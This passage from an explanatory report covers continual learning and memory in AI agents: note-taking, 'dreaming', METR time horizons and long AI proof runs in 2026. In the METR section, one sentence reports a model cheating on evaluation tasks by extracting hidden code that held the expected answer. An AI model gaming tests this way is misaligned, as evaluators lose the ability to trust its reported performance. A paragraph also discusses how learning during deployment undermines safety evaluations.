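In test-time training, the system changes its weights while it works on a problem. It can generate many attempts at one problem, score them, train on the best and repeat. This needs a reliable automatic score, so it suits searching for a faster program better than working on a conjecture where every partial attempt has failed. Another version trains on a long text while reading it, which stores some of the content in the weights. S&P Global (2026) singles out one such method, TTT-E2E, as a possibly more viable path to continual learning.

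Sparse updates are meant to limit the damage to old knowledge. The model gets a large bank of memory slots, each piece of text uses only a few of them, and training changes only the slots most closely tied to the new material. In the bird network, this would mean changing the weight for "penguin" while leaving "bird" alone. This suggests that the more a method protects old knowledge, the less new material can correct it.

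The last approach builds fast and slow parameters into one model. Google researchers published one such design, Titans, at the end of 2024. A small part of the network changes its own weights when the text is unexpected, while the rest stays fixed. Their later design, Hope, has several parts that update at different speeds. In one experiment with Hope, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language when it learned the second, but with three update speeds it kept nearly all of the first. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

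In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a system that combines these ideas. It would learn quickly in context, keep a separate long-term store, and occasionally train the main model on what the store has accumulated. The design closely follows the brain theory, but they have not built it.

### Forgetting, lasting errors and safety tests

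Forgetting is the oldest objection to in-weight learning, but it has weakened. In the blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points out that companies train language models in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Large models with broad earlier training forget much less than the small networks in which researchers first studied the problem. Dorovatas and colleagues still consider forgetting a serious obstacle to frequent updates.

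Training can also damage in-context learning. As Park's models got better at answering from their weights, they sometimes got worse at answering with the news item in context, although longer training often repaired this.

Errors may be a bigger problem for research. Wiles believed for months that a flawed part of his proof was complete. If an AI instance had recorded that belief in its notes, somebody could have corrected one line. If it had used Self-QA, the error would have affected hundreds of questions and answers, and then many weights. Park and colleagues note that methods for editing a single fact in the weights often leave the model's answers to related questions inconsistent.

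Changing weights also undermines safety testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers now keep training separate from use, so evaluators test the same model that people use. If a thousand instances each updated their weights from their own work, they would soon become a thousand different models, none quite the same as the one that passed the test. Notes can also change an instance's behaviour, but people can read them.

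### Whether continual learning is the bottleneck

Continual learning means that a system keeps improving throughout its existence. Dorovatas and colleagues call adaptation the missing cornerstone of intelligence. They argue that a frozen model can't adjust to fundamental changes in its surroundings, and that a growing store of text eventually becomes too large to use or loses important details when compressed. Lampinen's main concern is that language models' knowledge does not build on itself, which Lampinen considers their weakest area. By contrast, a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better.

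On the other side, *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory files, summaries and long contexts will make models quite good at continual learning in 2026 and 2027 without changing their weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called continual learning "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Lampinen also grants that a particular goal may not require continual learning, since language models seem to have reached new insights without it.

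The experiments so far favour the second view for small pieces of knowledge. A model usually makes better use of a new fact in its context than of the same fact after simple training, so unfreezing the weights would not by itself give an instance what a human researcher gains from a year of work. But the facts in these experiments fit into a few sentences or documents. None of the experiments taught a model a new framework that takes a person months to learn, where learning in weights should have its greatest advantage.

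As far as public information shows, the leading laboratories' models in late 2026 still have fixed weights while they work, and an instance keeps only text between sessions. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. Its context window holds one million tokens, so much of the earlier text must have left the context by then. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects many companies to adopt this kind of text-based learning because people can inspect and reverse it easily. It argues that companies would need good answers about forgetting, privacy, malicious data and how to undo a bad update before they could routinely change the weights.

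## Notes and offline reorganisation in AI agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a search engine or a file editor until it finishes its task. An agent with fixed weights can continue working on a problem after its context window fills up only if software saves some of the text and puts it back later. The saved text can range from complete logs to summaries of a few lines. Shorter forms are easier to use but leave something out.

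### From a full log to a short brief

Compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text, is the simplest method. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) explains that when the company's programming agent, Claude Code, does this, the summary keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and drops repetitive output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. A gentler method deletes only the old results of tool calls, such as the text of a file the agent has finished reading. Anthropic reports that combining this method with a folder for notes improved performance by 39% on an internal search test.

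AAIF's *Agent memory* calls the summary a "lossy boundary". It describes how the agent software OpenClaw can prompt the agent to save important information to files before compaction.

Files also survive the end of a session. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments with several kinds of file, which a Korean summary, 박's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), sorts into four layers. Raw logs record everything the user asked and the agent did. Notes contain what the agent judged worth keeping. Topic pages, linked like a wiki, combine material from many logs and notes. The fourth layer is a short brief that the software loads at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to look for it.

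Suppose an instance is trying to prove a bound for every whole number *n*. On Monday it finds by computer that method A works for every odd *n* up to 99 but fails for even *n*, because an error term grows. The finding might pass through the layers like this:

| Layer | What it contains | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The program, its output and the instance's reasoning, at 40,000 tokens | Nothing, but a later instance has to find it |
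| Compaction summary | "A works for odd *n*. For even *n* the error term grows." | The limit of 99 is missing |
| Note | "A fails because the error term grows." | The odd numbers are missing |
| Topic page on failed methods | "A, B and C fail because of error terms." | B and C failed for different reasons |
| Brief | "Avoid methods with error terms." | It rules out a method that may prove half the theorem |

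Each step looks like reasonable shortening, but the brief would steer all later sessions away from a promising method. A mistake in the brief does the most damage because every session starts with it. The brief has to be short, partly because models follow long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code's automatic memory loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments.

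Findings can also get lost when agents work together. When a lead agent sends a second agent to explore a question, the second agent may read tens of thousands of tokens but often reports back in 1,000 to 2,000.

### What models write down

An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, as Faraday did with his indexes. Anthropic tested how well its models do this on *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents can use what they learned earlier. In one task the agent queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer it sees the correct one and can write a note. Anthropic started each question in a new session, so only the folder of notes carried over.

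According to 机器之心, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses scattered across files, while Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of guessing why an answer was wrong, testing the guess, and saving the resulting rule with the evidence for it. 박 reports that Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.655 without notes and 0.838 with them, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 without and 0.833 with them.

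These are large gains, but the task is much easier to learn from than research. The agent gets the correct answer after every question, so it soon finds out if one of its rules is wrong. An instance working on a conjecture might not find out for months.

Instructions helped the weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, most. It read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when Anthropic told it to read its notes first and to test its guesses. More specific rules could do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, the models lost most of the benefit of having notes. A record of failures is valuable in research, but an agent evidently also needs to know what worked.

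In a longer test, Claude models played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a map, trains creatures and wins badges. 机器之心 compares the folders of two models after about 10,000 steps:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9, plus an overview |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time looking through them. At around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without taking any action in the game.

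Fable 5 wrote down plans, routes and rules it had worked out, which would otherwise have disappeared with the context. It did not record its money or position, because the game shows both on screen every turn. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes and finished the game.

Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges even with Sonnet 3.7's folder, so the comparison doesn't show how much a small folder helps. It does show that an agent can spend its effort keeping records instead of working on the problem, like the relay programmers who used their ten minutes to tidy the shared document.

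### Sleep-time compute

An agent that writes notes during a session has to judge their importance immediately, but it can also review them later, when it has no other task. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), by researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, is the precursor of this idea.

Many requests consist of some material and a question about it, and a model normally starts thinking only when it has both. In sleep-time compute, the model works through the material before the question arrives and writes down conclusions that might be useful. Suppose the material describes a stall that sells apples at three for £2 and sold 45 on Monday. The model can work out in advance that the stall took £30, and then needs very little further work to answer a question about Monday's takings.

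The researchers compared sleep-time compute with pass@k, in which a model makes *k* attempts at a question and succeeds if any of them is right. This standard is generous because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe. Sleep-time compute still did better on every task when both methods could use the same number of tokens after the question arrived. However, when the model could use many tokens on the question itself, it did slightly better without the preparation.

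The comparison with pass@k doesn't count the tokens the model used in advance. Preparation helps most when many questions draw on the same material and the questions are predictable. A long research project meets the first condition, but often not the second.

### How dreaming works

Anthropic's "dreaming" applies the same idea to an agent's own records. With the finding about method A, it could go as follows:

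1. Between working sessions, the software starts a separate session and gives the model the notes and the logs.
2. The model reads the note "A fails because the error term grows" and looks up Monday's log.
3. It finds that all the failures were for even *n*, and that the odd cases passed up to 99.
4. It corrects the note and adds a link to the log.
5. It corrects the topic page, merges duplicate pages, and moves details out of the brief.
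6. The next working session starts with the corrected brief.

In the Pokémon experiment, an incorrect note misled Claude. The player gets past a mountain called Mt. Moon by entering a cave on the west side and leaving it on the east side. Near the entrance are a building called the Pokémon Center and a ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude wrote down that the Pokémon Center was on the east side. When it left the building, it therefore believed that it had already crossed the mountain, and it fell off the ledge.

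Anthropic ran a dreaming session on the folder that contained this error. Claude compared the note with the log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It then went straight back to Mt. Moon in the game and eventually reached the next city. With the uncorrected note, it fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the town before the mountain, and never reached that city.

This is one error in one game, and the log contained the evidence needed to correct it. Dreaming is less likely to help if the log itself contains the mistake. Wiles's flawed argument looked complete to him, and a model that rereads its own flawed proof may well accept it again. Someone would need to add a new check, such as another reader or a proof checker.

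Dreaming in AI agents, like sleep, happens between periods of work, goes back over recent experience, and can turn particular events into general knowledge. Both can also produce false generalisations, as when people who slept after studying a list of words were more likely to remember a word that had not been on it.

Replay in the brain and dreaming in AI agents work very differently. Replay changes connections between neurons, so a person wakes up slightly different. Dreaming rewrites text without changing the model's weights, so it has no effect until the software or the agent puts that text into a context. One advantage of dreaming is that the model can check a note against an exact record of what happened, which the brain doesn't keep. 박 notes that Anthropic's experiments don't show that agents remember in the way human brains do.

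### Topic pages and searching

Besides correcting notes, Anthropic used dreaming to build topic pages, which comes closer to turning scattered observations into one idea.

The material came from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. It consisted of about 350,000 internal files, or some 420 million tokens, which is far more than any context window can hold. Over 128 sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then scored the model's answers to 25 questions. 机器之心 gives these results:

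| What Claude could use | Share of grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki could not replace searching the files, but Claude answered better with both than with search alone. The gain was eight percentage points on only 25 questions, so a different set of questions could give a noticeably different result.

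The wiki also reduced token use by about 20,000 per question. If building it took 500,000 tokens per session (an invented figure), the total would be 64 million tokens, and it would take 3,200 questions to save that many. A research project may never involve that many questions, in which case the wiki would be worth building only if it improved the answers.

Topic pages helped more when a question required combining several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several files, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki of topic pages and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where the answers were often in a single file, the wiki had no clear benefit. In one case Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes, without abstracting anything.

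In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) doubts that agents need such layers. Kumar's company, Hatchery, let an agent query a complete log of its past with ordinary database commands and text search. Hatchery reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all major memory benchmarks, that the results improved with stronger models, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar thinks this is because notes and summaries discard information before anyone knows the question, whereas an agent with a log can decide what matters once it has the question. In the method A example, an agent that searched the log would find the odd cases intact.

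The two companies' results may differ because their tasks differed. Looking up a past event in a log resembles the legal task, where search was enough. A question such as "what do our failed methods have in common?" requires many entries at once, and search works only if the agent can think of what to search for. The companies also ran different tests, and both have products to promote. But both favour keeping the log, since Dreaming needs it to check notes and Kumar proposes summaries built on top of a log that nobody may alter.

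### When an instance is stuck

People who are stuck on a problem do somewhat better after a break, perhaps because wrong ideas fade or because the mind keeps making connections. An AI instance that stops for a week has the same weights and the same text when it continues, so a pause has neither effect. A developer has to imitate these effects on purpose.

Starting with an empty context is the closest counterpart to forgetting. It removes the failed attempts that may be drawing the model back to the same approach. But the new instance has the same weights, so it may well have the same first idea. And if it reads the old notes, it can adopt the mistakes in them, as in the Pokémon run with the uncorrected note.

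A fair test would randomly divide many instances stuck on the same problems into three groups, all with the same number of tokens left. The first would continue, the second would start again from scratch, and the third would start again with their notes. If the second group did best, the earlier attempts were a hindrance. If the third did best, the notes preserved something useful and the restart removed something harmful.

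In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen proposed an AI counterpart to unconscious work, the other explanation. A background program would repeatedly pick two ideas from memory and have a model look for an interesting connection. A second model would judge the results, and the program would save the few good ones for later rounds to build on. This closely resembles Poincaré's hooked atoms, with the second model in place of the mathematician's sense of beauty.

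The difficulty is that a memory of 10,000 ideas contains about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless. The judge also has to be very accurate. If one pair in a million is valuable, there are 50 good ones, but a judge that wrongly accepts one bad pair in a thousand will let through about 50,000 bad ones. The essay proposes daydreaming but doesn't test it. Branwen wanted to explain why language models had not yet made breakthroughs. They have since made some, so daydreaming may not be necessary for discovery, though it could still help.

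### Wrong, outdated and unread notes

More capable models write better notes, but they still store guesses as facts. In the Pokémon experiment, Fable 5 failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the game's easiest creatures to catch. It then changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once, and wrote down a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule, but in later sessions the model would read it as established.

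Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent with append-only memory, which adds new entries but never removes old ones, scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A plausible reason is that an agent without notes has to check the current facts, whereas one with notes may find the old fact and stop there. In research, this could happen whenever someone corrects a definition halfway through a project, since every earlier note still uses the old one.

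Models don't reliably resolve conflicts between old and new notes by themselves. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps all its knowledge in a folder of notes and small programs while it learns unfamiliar games. When the task changed, every model in the study set up a separate part of the folder for the new task instead of reconciling the old notes with it, and outdated notes sometimes made the agent perform worse.

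Keeping notes separate can be the right choice if the tasks really are different. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired faulty programs of several types over 12 rounds and saved instructions for later. An instruction that helped with one type could hurt with another. When the agent retrieved only instructions for the type it was working on, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons, separate memory beat shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing was slightly worse than never updating the memory. But researchers often make progress by applying a method from one area to another, and an agent that sees only notes from the same area would miss such a method.

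Agents can also damage each other's notes. In another of Anthropic's legal tasks, several agents wrote to one table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on the table contained 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then revised its own instructions so that a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the next briefing contained all 57. Because Claude revised the instructions in response to failures on this task, they may not work as well on other contracts.

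Even a correct and current note is useless if the agent never sees it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives agents a long series of puzzles, each with a hidden rule to work out from a few examples, and some puzzles return in new versions. Lorica reports that one system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six entries from memory before seeing which puzzle came next. The agent received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available in memory, or 26%. A person leafing through a notebook can at least come across a useful note by accident.

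Dreaming could fix some of these problems, but *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) lists several limits that remain in Anthropic's system. Writing notes takes effort away from the main task, dreaming uses extra computation, and the model can't keep rechecking everything it has stored. It also still has difficulty predicting what will matter later.

### Remembering and getting better

A researcher who has spent years in a field remembers old results and is also better at new problems. *Continual-ARC* tests these abilities separately at the end of its puzzle series, using fresh versions of the old puzzles and 100 puzzles the agent has never seen. Methods that leave the weights fixed and change only the prompts, notes and tools gained little or nothing on the unseen puzzles. Training a small model's weights with guidance from a stronger model raised the small model's success rate on unseen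 puzzles from about 18% to 62%, according to Lorica, though part of that gain came from learning to use the agent software.

The puzzles have unrelated rules, so notes from one may have contained little that could help with another. The parts of a research problem are more connected, and a lemma proved in March may be useful for a proof in June. Newer benchmarks are closer to this. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, which uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learned in earlier tasks. Continual AutoResearch itself gives an agent a series of machine-learning projects. The agent has to form hypotheses, run experiments and choose a final solution on a fixed budget. The benchmark measures whether records of earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores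 and its final results.

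## How long one AI instance can usefully pursue a problem

With good notes, an AI instance can in principle work on a problem for as long as someone pays to run it. It should continue if its next day of work will achieve more than a fresh instance's first day would. Reports of long AI runs seldom include this comparison, and usually give one of three other numbers.

### Four measures of a long run

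In this invented example, an instance starts trying to prove a lemma at 9 a.m. on Monday and succeeds at 9 p.m. on Wednesday.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | 60 hours |
| Serial tokens | The longest chain of reasoning in which each part can build on the last | 3 million |
| Human time | How long a person would need for the same task | Two weeks |
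| Useful duration | How long the instance can continue before a fresh start would achieve more with the same tokens | 20 hours |

In this example the instance did find a proof, but a fresh start on Tuesday morning would probably have found one sooner.

Elapsed time includes waiting for programs to run. A large token total doesn't show that any one instance thought for long. At the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, one instance can write at most about 22 million tokens in 60 hours. Sixty instances working in parallel could write 24 million in little more than an hour, but each would write only 400,000.

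### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model should complete in half its attempts.

To find it, METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

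*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 40 hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people timed were new to each task, so the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a week than to what an experienced employee could.

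Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for a year, that length would grow from 40 hours to about 400.

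The trend is more certain than the horizons. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test task. METR (2026) put only 31 of the previous set's 228 tasks at eight hours or more, and warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours.

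*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimated horizon of 40 hours, a working week, could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

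Equal multiples of human time also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depended heavily on how METR (2026) counted runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

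For research, METR's definition of a task matters as much as the numbers. A long task resembles debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. The horizon therefore measures connected work, which a long proof requires, but it does not show whether a model that has failed for a week should continue.

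### An illustrative model of work across episodes

A simple calculation illustrates how notes could limit the time an instance can usefully spend on a problem. It assumes a value for the notes that nobody has measured.

Let *C* be the size of the context window. Each token of work leaves *g* tokens of notes, and the instance has to reread all its notes in every later episode. The first episode has the whole window for new work. The second has *C* − *gC*, because the notes from the first take up the rest. If *W*ₙ is the total work after *n* episodes, then

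*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ + (*C* − *gW*ₙ₋₁)

and it follows that

*W*ₙ = (*C*/*g*)(1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ)

The total stays below *C*/*g*, however large *n* becomes. If the window holds a million tokens and every 20 tokens of work leave one token of notes (*g* = 0.05), the limit is 20 million tokens.

| Episodes completed | Total work | Notes to reread | Room for new work in the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 50,000 | 950,000 |
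| 10 | 8 million | 401,000 | 599,000 |
| 45 | 18 million | 901,000 | 99,000 |

After 45 episodes, the instance has done 90% of the work it can ever do. Writing the 18 million tokens takes about two days at 103 tokens per second. The instance could continue for a year after that, but it would spend nearly all of each episode catching up, like the relay programmers who used their ten minutes to read the shared document.

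Better ways of storing what the instance has learned change the result considerably.

| Change | Ceiling | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notes are five times shorter (*g* = 0.01) | 100 million | It reaches 90% after about 230 episodes |
| The instance rereads only the most relevant tenth of its notes | 200 million | It reaches 90% after about 460 episodes |
| It never loads more than 100,000 tokens of notes | None | It does at least 900,000 tokens of new work per episode |
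| Offline reorganisation halves the notes after every tenth episode | None | It settles at about 5.7 million tokens per ten episodes |
| Training moves half of the notes into the weights | 40 million | It reaches 90% after about 91 episodes |

Selective retrieval and repeated reorganisation can remove the ceiling, whereas a larger window only raises it. But each method has a drawback that the formula leaves out. An instance that loads only some of its notes may miss the one it needs. If each search finds the right note 90% of the time, an instance that needs three notes for a step will find all three only 73% of the time. Weight updates, including test-time training, help only if the model can use what it has learned, not just recite it.

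The formula also treats every token of work as equally valuable, so it underrates long projects. Early work may be mostly failed attempts, and the notes on fifty of them may shrink to one line when somebody finds the theorem that explains them all. An instance that makes such discoveries would have a falling *g*. A person gets the same advantage from a new chunk, except that the instance must still load the line in every session.

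### Errors at the handoff

The calculation so far assumes that every note is correct. Suppose instead that each episode rewrites the previous episode's notes, and that a detail has a 98% chance of surviving each handoff intact. After 50 handoffs, the chance that the detail is still right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If a proof depends on ten such details and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are still right is about 1 in 24,000.

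Shorter notes probably lose more details. If compressing the notes further lowered the chance that a detail survives each handoff from 98% to 95%, the detail would last through 50 handoffs only 8% of the time. Compression would then increase the maximum amount of work but lower its quality.

An instance can avoid most of this by storing the original result in a file and consulting that file in each episode, rather than copying from earlier copies. An error can then enter only when the instance first writes the result down. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, can also catch errors. If a later instance writes down a lemma wrongly, the steps that depend on it will usually fail, and the program shows exactly where. No similar check catches a mistaken remark such as "method A is hopeless", since that is advice and not a theorem.

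### The long runs of 2026

Several AI projects in 2026 ran for days or weeks, and most of them had some way to check results exactly.

The shortest effort was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength after the model had worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

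Two longer projects turned existing human proofs into formal ones. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents, working under one researcher, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

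The remaining cases concern the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. A proof would establish how closely the primes follow their average distribution. In August, an unreleased Claude model raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions, tried 650 ideas that failed, and then coordinated about 60 subagents. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis.

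The last column of the table is partly inference from the kind of work involved.

| Result | Length | Instances | What people did | What carried the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | 60 hours | One model, possibly many copies | One researcher worked with it | Probably code, test results and the researcher |
| Aaronson-Ambainis | Third day | One system, possibly many copies | Built the system and later studied the proof | Probably the system's stored text |
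| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | One researcher ran the project; earlier mathematicians supplied the proof | Lean files and the published proof |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | Staff directed the agents; earlier mathematicians supplied the proof | Formal files and the published proof |
| Zeta zeros | Two sessions | About 60 subagents and a coordinator | Set the original task, examined the result and helped formalise it | The coordinator's context and files |
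| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks | Unclear | Alpöge supplied the approach and guided the work | Alpöge, Lean files and published results |

None of these runs clearly shows one instance thinking for weeks. The zeta project used 31 million tokens across 60 subagents, or about half a million each, which fits in one context window. The work was surely less evenly spread than that, since the failed ideas came first. Even so, a 50-token note on each of the 650 failures would take up only 32,500 tokens, or about 3% of a million-token window.

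The formal proofs are also less like one long thought than their size suggests. At ten tokens a line, which is a low guess, 13 million lines of Lean would fill 130 million-token context windows. But an instance that uses a theorem needs only its statement, because the checker guarantees that the proof behind it is complete. These theorems are close to the stable groups in Simon's parable of the watchmakers, since the project loses at most the theorem an instance was working on when it stopped. The published proofs had also already shown how to divide most of the work, and researchers usually lack such a plan.

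In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which was expected to take years. That made it an enormous task when measured in human time, but much of it consisted of pieces that agents could prove in parallel. Under METR's rule, those pieces would count as many shorter tasks.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the best test of whether files and a proof checker can replace a researcher's lasting understanding, because there is no human proof to copy.

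*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. Alpöge set out to combine two different ideas that appeared in a simpler version of the problem, and found the right setting for trying this on the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, making dozens of suggestions that amazed him. One was to use a chain of transformations of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge refers to Claude in the singular, but more than one instance may have taken part.

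His timeline begins on 6 October with a result announced by OpenAI and ends on 16 November. He thus started from another company's published result, much as Perelman started from Hamilton's work. Alpöge also had years of training in number theory and had worked with Claude for months, so at least one participant kept an understanding of the problem from session to session. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding it.

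The formal proof has 17.4 million lines, and the Lean community has verified it. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than 600 days. Alpöge's short description doesn't help other specialists much. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

So the checker did replace human understanding in establishing that the theorem is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by 20 November, while several without one had. If every lemma an instance uses passes a checker, neither that instance nor the next one to use its files can spend months building on a flawed lemma, as Wiles did.

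Choosing the approach still required understanding. The Lean checker can detect that a step doesn't follow, but it can't suggest combining two ideas from a simpler problem. Alpöge made that choice, and Claude, whose weights contain much of existing number theory, made many of the later ones. Perhaps a project needs lasting understanding only of the field, which the weights provide, and can keep everything specific to the problem in files. The Riemann proof is consistent with this, but also with the view that the human kept the project coherent.

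Running the project again with new people and instances could help decide between these views. One group would get only the Lean files and try to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, a generalisation that Alpöge expects the method to work for. A second group would get the same task and files, but would also work with Alpöge. If the first group did about as well as the second, that would suggest the files contain most of what matters.

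Human mathematicians will want more than the files. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years. But it can also go much faster, and in a post on the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, he reports that experts had gone through it and understood it within weeks. A machine proof isn't necessarily opaque, and Alpöge thinks this one will soon become much simpler.

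### Work without an exact check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A biologist choosing an experiment, or a mathematician choosing a definition, may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. Models do worse on such work, partly because of how developers train them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can score the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

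METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers did not find any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are too few tasks to estimate a reliable doubling time for judgement.

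Companies' internal records suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents finish research work at the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

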